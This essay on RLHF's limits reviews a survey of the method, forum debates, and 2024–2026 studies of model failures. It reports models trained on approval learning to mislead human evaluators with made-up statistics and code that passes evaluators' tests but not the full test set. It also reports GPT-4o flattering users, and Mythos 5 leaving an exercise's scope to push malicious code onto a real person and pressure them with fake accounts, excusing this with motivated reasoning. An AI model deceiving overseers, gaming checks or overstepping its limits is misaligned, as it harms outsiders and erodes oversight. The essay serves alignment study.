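The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, covered the survey for a general audience in *AI Safety Newsletter #18*. It focused on the concerns that evaluators may not represent everyone and that training on approval encourages deception. On the first, it reported that half of OpenAI's evaluators in 2020 were between 25 and 34 years old. On the second, it described an OpenAI experiment in which evaluators rewarded a simulated robot hand for grabbing a ball. The robot learned to hold its hand between the ball and the observer, so that it only appeared to grab the ball. It did this without any awareness of the observer, which shows that RLHF can produce deceptive behavior without any intention to deceive. The newsletter left out the survey's division of problems into tractable and fundamental ones, so its readers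 could not tell that Casper and coauthors thought better practice would fix more than half of them.

### Later citations and the "negative alignment tax"

Searches of LessWrong and of Mowshowitz's later newsletters found no post that cites the survey against a named person's claim. Overviews of alignment research did link to Segerie's Compendium in 2023 and 2024, and occasional posts still did in early 2026, though the most recent ones had one point each in the forum's voting.

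A 2024 dispute on LessWrong shows how easily critics of RLHF can attack a stronger claim than anyone made, though the survey was not central to it. An alignment tax is the extra cost of making an AI system aligned. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, the post that started the dispute, argued that some techniques might have a negative tax because they make a system more capable as well as safer, and that even a company interested only in profit would then adopt them. It gave RLHF as an early example, since RLHF had made chatbots both less toxic and more useful. The post also said that RLHF was "clearly not a perfect alignment technique, and it probably won't scale".

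A critic replied that RLHF makes alignment worse by covering up failures. The authors answered that this seemed false of current models, which refuse to help people make anthrax or bombs largely because of techniques like RLHF. The critic then rejected the idea that a model can be more or less aligned. On this view, AI's effect on society as a whole is what matters. Developers can use RLHF to train a model that removes spambots, but they can more easily use it to train a spambot that fools people.

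The critic expanded the argument in *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem*, which attacks the view that "RLHF has shown that alignment is quite tractable". The original post's authors replied that they didn't believe this and had explicitly said so. Much of the longer argument depends on a forecast that AI systems will fight one another without restraint, too fast for people to give feedback. One commenter questioned whether such conflict would force AI systems to pursue a single goal without limit, as the critic assumed. Another doubted that Christiano had ever intended RLHF to align a system's values, and suspected that the disagreement was really about AI risk in general.

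The survey would have supported the critic on one point, because Casper and coauthors also warn that people will struggle to notice many of RLHF's failures. It could not have refuted the original post, whose author had already conceded that RLHF probably won't scale.

Another commenter made a better objection, that alignment work can make AI more useful on average while safe transformative AI can still be harder to build than the dangerous kind. A negative tax on average usefulness therefore gives little reason for optimism that safe transformative AI will be easier to build. The authors accepted the distinction and said they were looking for techniques that would make the safe route the competitive one.

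### RLHF alone and current methods together

Harms had a similar problem with Bentham's Bulldog, whose 70% estimate 1a3orn had read as a claim about current methods in general. Bentham's Bulldog confirmed that reading when Harms later asked, and Harms updated the note in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* to say so. Harms had also pointed out that most of the computing power used in training went to pretraining, AI feedback and verifiable rewards, and much less to RLHF.

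The survey is evidence against the view that RLHF alone is enough for alignment, because it identifies problems that more or better human feedback of the same kind cannot fully solve, above all people's inability to judge hard tasks. Casper and coauthors don't estimate how likely RLHF is to fail when developers combine it with AI feedback, automatic checks and monitoring. But they recommend combining methods, so they evidently think the other methods can help.

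To use the survey against Bentham's Bulldog, a critic would have to show that the other methods would probably fail in the same cases. The survey partly supports this, since AI judges learn from text that people wrote and any system trained on a finite sample can misgeneralize. These arguments show that all the methods could fail together, but a 70% estimate already allows a 30% chance of that, so the critic would also need evidence that the true chance is higher.

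## What later evidence says about the disputed points

Researchers and companies have since made some of the measurements the survey lacked. But the leading companies now train models on much more than human comparisons, so a failure in a 2026 model is evidence about current methods in general, and much weaker evidence about RLHF in the strict sense.

### Pleasing people instead of helping them

If evaluators reliably miss some kind of error, training should favor that error. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two small language models with about 7 billion parameters each. One read a passage a few thousand words long, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve coding problems. The researchers had the correct answers,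 so they could check both the models' work and the evaluators' judgments of it.

They hired 35 experienced readers for the questions and ten students who knew Python for the programs. Evaluators had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and they earned more when they judged correctly. Nobody told them whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Training signal | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
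|---|---|---|
| Questions: reward model fitted to untimed human judgments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions: reward model fitted to chatbot users' preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs: passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the share of outputs people approved of rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness hardly improved. The evaluators in the first row were wrong more than half the time, so they would have done better by choosing between the two answers at random.

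After training, the question-answering model's answers included made-up statistics that sounded authoritative, and its arguments for wrong answers were consistent, whereas the original model's had often been contradictory. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few tests they wrote themselves. In one case the new program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, against 58.3% for the original model's attempt, but it passed every test its evaluator wrote. The students who evaluated the programs spent slightly longer on those written after training, and between 71% and 90% of evaluators got worse, depending on the setup, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

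Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The damage therefore came from the gap between what people approve of and what is correct, as critics of RLHF had argued, and not from reinforcement learning by itself.

Defenders can point out that the models were small and the deadlines short. The experiment didn't test giving evaluators more time, which is the sort of improvement that Casper and coauthors call tractable. But the reward model in the first row was trained on judgments made without a time limit, and evaluators' errors rose most in that setup. Careful feedback during training did not prevent errors by people who later judged the answers under a time limit.

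The experiment also bears on one of the survey's recommended safeguards, research into how models work internally. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on models whose training had unintentionally taught them to mislead people.

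A much larger system showed a related fault in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged them to make impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after finishing the rollout. Harms blamed training on human approval, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a more complicated explanation.

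OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its written rules and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked good by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

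The update also got through testing. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could block a launch, and it released the update because of the users' reaction. It later called this "the wrong call". Asking users whether they like a flattering model has the weakness Casper and colleagues had warned of in tests based on approval.

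An optimist can fairly reply that the previous mix of signals had kept flattery under control and that OpenAI noticed the problem within days. These points suggest that developers can manage sycophancy when users can recognize it, which is easier with gushing praise than with a subtle error in a program. Because OpenAI combined many signals, the episode doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF in the strict sense, but the suspected signal was direct human approval.

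### Good behavior in new settings

The survey's other main worry was that a model could behave well in training and badly elsewhere. Companies now use the same models to hold conversations and to work alone for hours with software tools, so it matters whether good behavior in the first setting carries over to the second. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported such a failure in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. After safety training on chat-style prompts, the model still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model takes actions instead of only answering.

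A more public case followed in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in a cybersecurity exercise. The model was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Instead, it tried to get malicious code into a software project run by someone unconnected to the exercise, and used fake accounts to pressure that person. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model exceeded the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off.

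Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. The team included Xander Davies, a lead author of the RLHF survey. Long tasks produce more text than a model can work with at once, so the software periodically has the model summarize its progress and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 statements indicating that the target was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. They either let the model continue from there or asked it about its situation.

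With about four statements added, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still attacked in all 25 runs that included all 16 statements. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in one comparison showed some version of this gap between answers and actions, often attacking in circumstances where they answered, if asked, that real people would suffer. The result depended partly on the question, and the gap was clear in three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

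Mythos 5 often excused the attack by reasoning that its target was simulated. When asked whether the person was real, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in 90% of its answers, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favored conclusions that help a model finish its task, whether or not the evidence supports them. They say their evidence for this cause is indirect because they didn't know the details of Anthropic's training.

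Mythos 5 partly fits Samin's point that a model can understand human values without acting on them, since it could usually identify what was wrong with the attack. But it is not an example of a model with the hidden goal in Samin's argument. The researchers thought it was most likely trying to complete its assignment, and it wrote much of its faulty reasoning where they could read it.

They also ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios to find out whether the incident was a fluke. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it did not.

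| Model | Runs with an attempt | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
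| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 is the study's strongest support for the view that developers can correct bad behavior once they find it. But Mythos 5.1 may have behaved better because it suspected a test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. A model that behaves well for this reason may behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate how often it would attack real people.

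GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly stopped when an attack looked impractical. A more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead. Even for Opus 5.5, a true rate of up to about 1% is compatible with seeing no attempts in 300 runs, and even a much lower rate would matter in a system that performs millions of tasks.

These results fit Belrose and Pope's argument in one respect, because the replays relied on being able to run the same experiment on a model repeatedly. But repetition is less useful if the model recognizes the experiment. The study doesn't show what RLHF contributed to these results, because companies trained the models with a mixture of methods and the researchers compared the finished models.

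### What the newer methods fix

Three kinds of training now supplement or replace human comparisons. The first is AI feedback. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticizes and rewrites answers according to written principles, then judges which of two answers follows the principles better. Developers train a reward model on those judgments, much as they would on human ones.

Using AI feedback guided by written principles eases the survey's problems about the cost and effort of human feedback. It helps less with misleading answers, reward hacking and misgeneralization, because the AI judge may misapply the principles and a policy can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. The survey's objection that the judge must itself be aligned still applies.

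A second method teaches the model to reason about a written specification before it answers. OpenAI introduced a version called deliberative alignment in late 2024. The model first learns from examples whose reasoning cites the relevant rules, then gets rewards for answers that a judge with access to the rules approves. A specification can include the reason one answer is better than another, which a simple comparison between them leaves out. A model that has learned the reason is more likely to handle a request unlike any in its training.

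Written rules help only if the model acts on them during a task, which Mythos 5 often failed to do. Other rewards in training can also outweigh the rules. OpenAI's rules explicitly discouraged sycophancy at the time of the GPT-4o update, but the combined reward signals still produced a sycophantic model.

The third method, verifiable rewards, uses a program to check the result. The program may compare a math answer with a known solution or run code against tests. A confident tone does not raise the reward, and the program can check work that no available person could follow. Where a reliable checker exists, this largely removes the problem, described in the survey, that people cannot judge hard tasks.

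The checker's quality then matters as much as the evaluators' did. In their programming experiment, Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments to train a reward model for code, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in each set. Those tests matched human verdicts almost as well as people's verdicts matched one another's. This was technically a verifiable reward, but it produced programs that fooled people. Rewarding programs for passing every test worked much better. A proof checker leaves even less room for cheating, but no program can check whether a business plan is honest or whether an action will hurt a stranger. Training that rewards finished tasks without reliably measuring the harm done along the way may encourage the kind of reasoning that the AISI researchers found in Mythos 5.

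So none of the three methods removes every fundamental problem, which leaves open whether the combination works well enough. Boaz Barak (2026), a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked on alignment at OpenAI, gave a cautiously optimistic answer in March in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*. He wrote that as models become more capable, they also become more aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their specifications. In his view, alignment could have stalled "as RLHF runs out of steam" but was still improving, even though AI had arguably passed the point where reliable human supervision could keep it safe.

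Barak credited this partly to the lack of significant scheming or collusion among models, which allows developers to use some models to monitor others. If that changed, he warned, alignment would become hard even to measure. He also thought that alignment was improving too slowly for the rising stakes, and that dishonesty and reward hacking remained unsolved. He rejected the idea that current models are aligned well enough to take over alignment research and complete it. He called the graphs "fake" in his title because they show his intuitions rather than data.

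He accepts the survey's claim about RLHF but denies that it settles the matter. If human supervision was going to run out and alignment has kept improving past that point, other methods must be responsible for some of the improvement. The AISI study, which came out seven months later, complicates the trend he described. In its scenarios, the more capable Mythos 5 attacked far more often than Opus 4.8, and GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The first comparison is rough because Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs. Newer Claude models then reversed the trend toward more attacks.

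Models may also be worse monitors than Barak hoped, even without any scheming. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four other incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access but was mistakenly connected to the internet. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in one of them, Anthropic's monitoring system would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's reasoning made its actions sound acceptable. However, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million suspicious transcripts and found no further cases as severe as those four. That suggests such incidents are rare, though the Claude model reviewing the transcripts might have accepted the same reasoning.

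In its *Risk Report* (2026) that August, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to be severely and pervasively misaligned without anyone having noticed. Its evidence included experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones. It made a weaker claim about the training itself, which it considered only "somewhat unlikely" to have produced such misalignment. Anthropic evidently did not think its training methods were enough to justify confidence.

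Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that catastrophic risk from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than alignment training or safeguards. They thought Anthropic's evidence fell well short of ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, though Jurkovic and colleagues say that it redacted nothing and that they changed no conclusions.

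If a model poses little risk because its capabilities are limited, that does little to support the claim that current training solves alignment. It isn't evidence that the training failed either, since a well-aligned model with the same capabilities would also pose little risk. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) similarly cited Claude Opus 4's limited capabilities in agreeing that the risk of sabotage was low.

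That reassurance becomes outdated as models improve. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but they also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.
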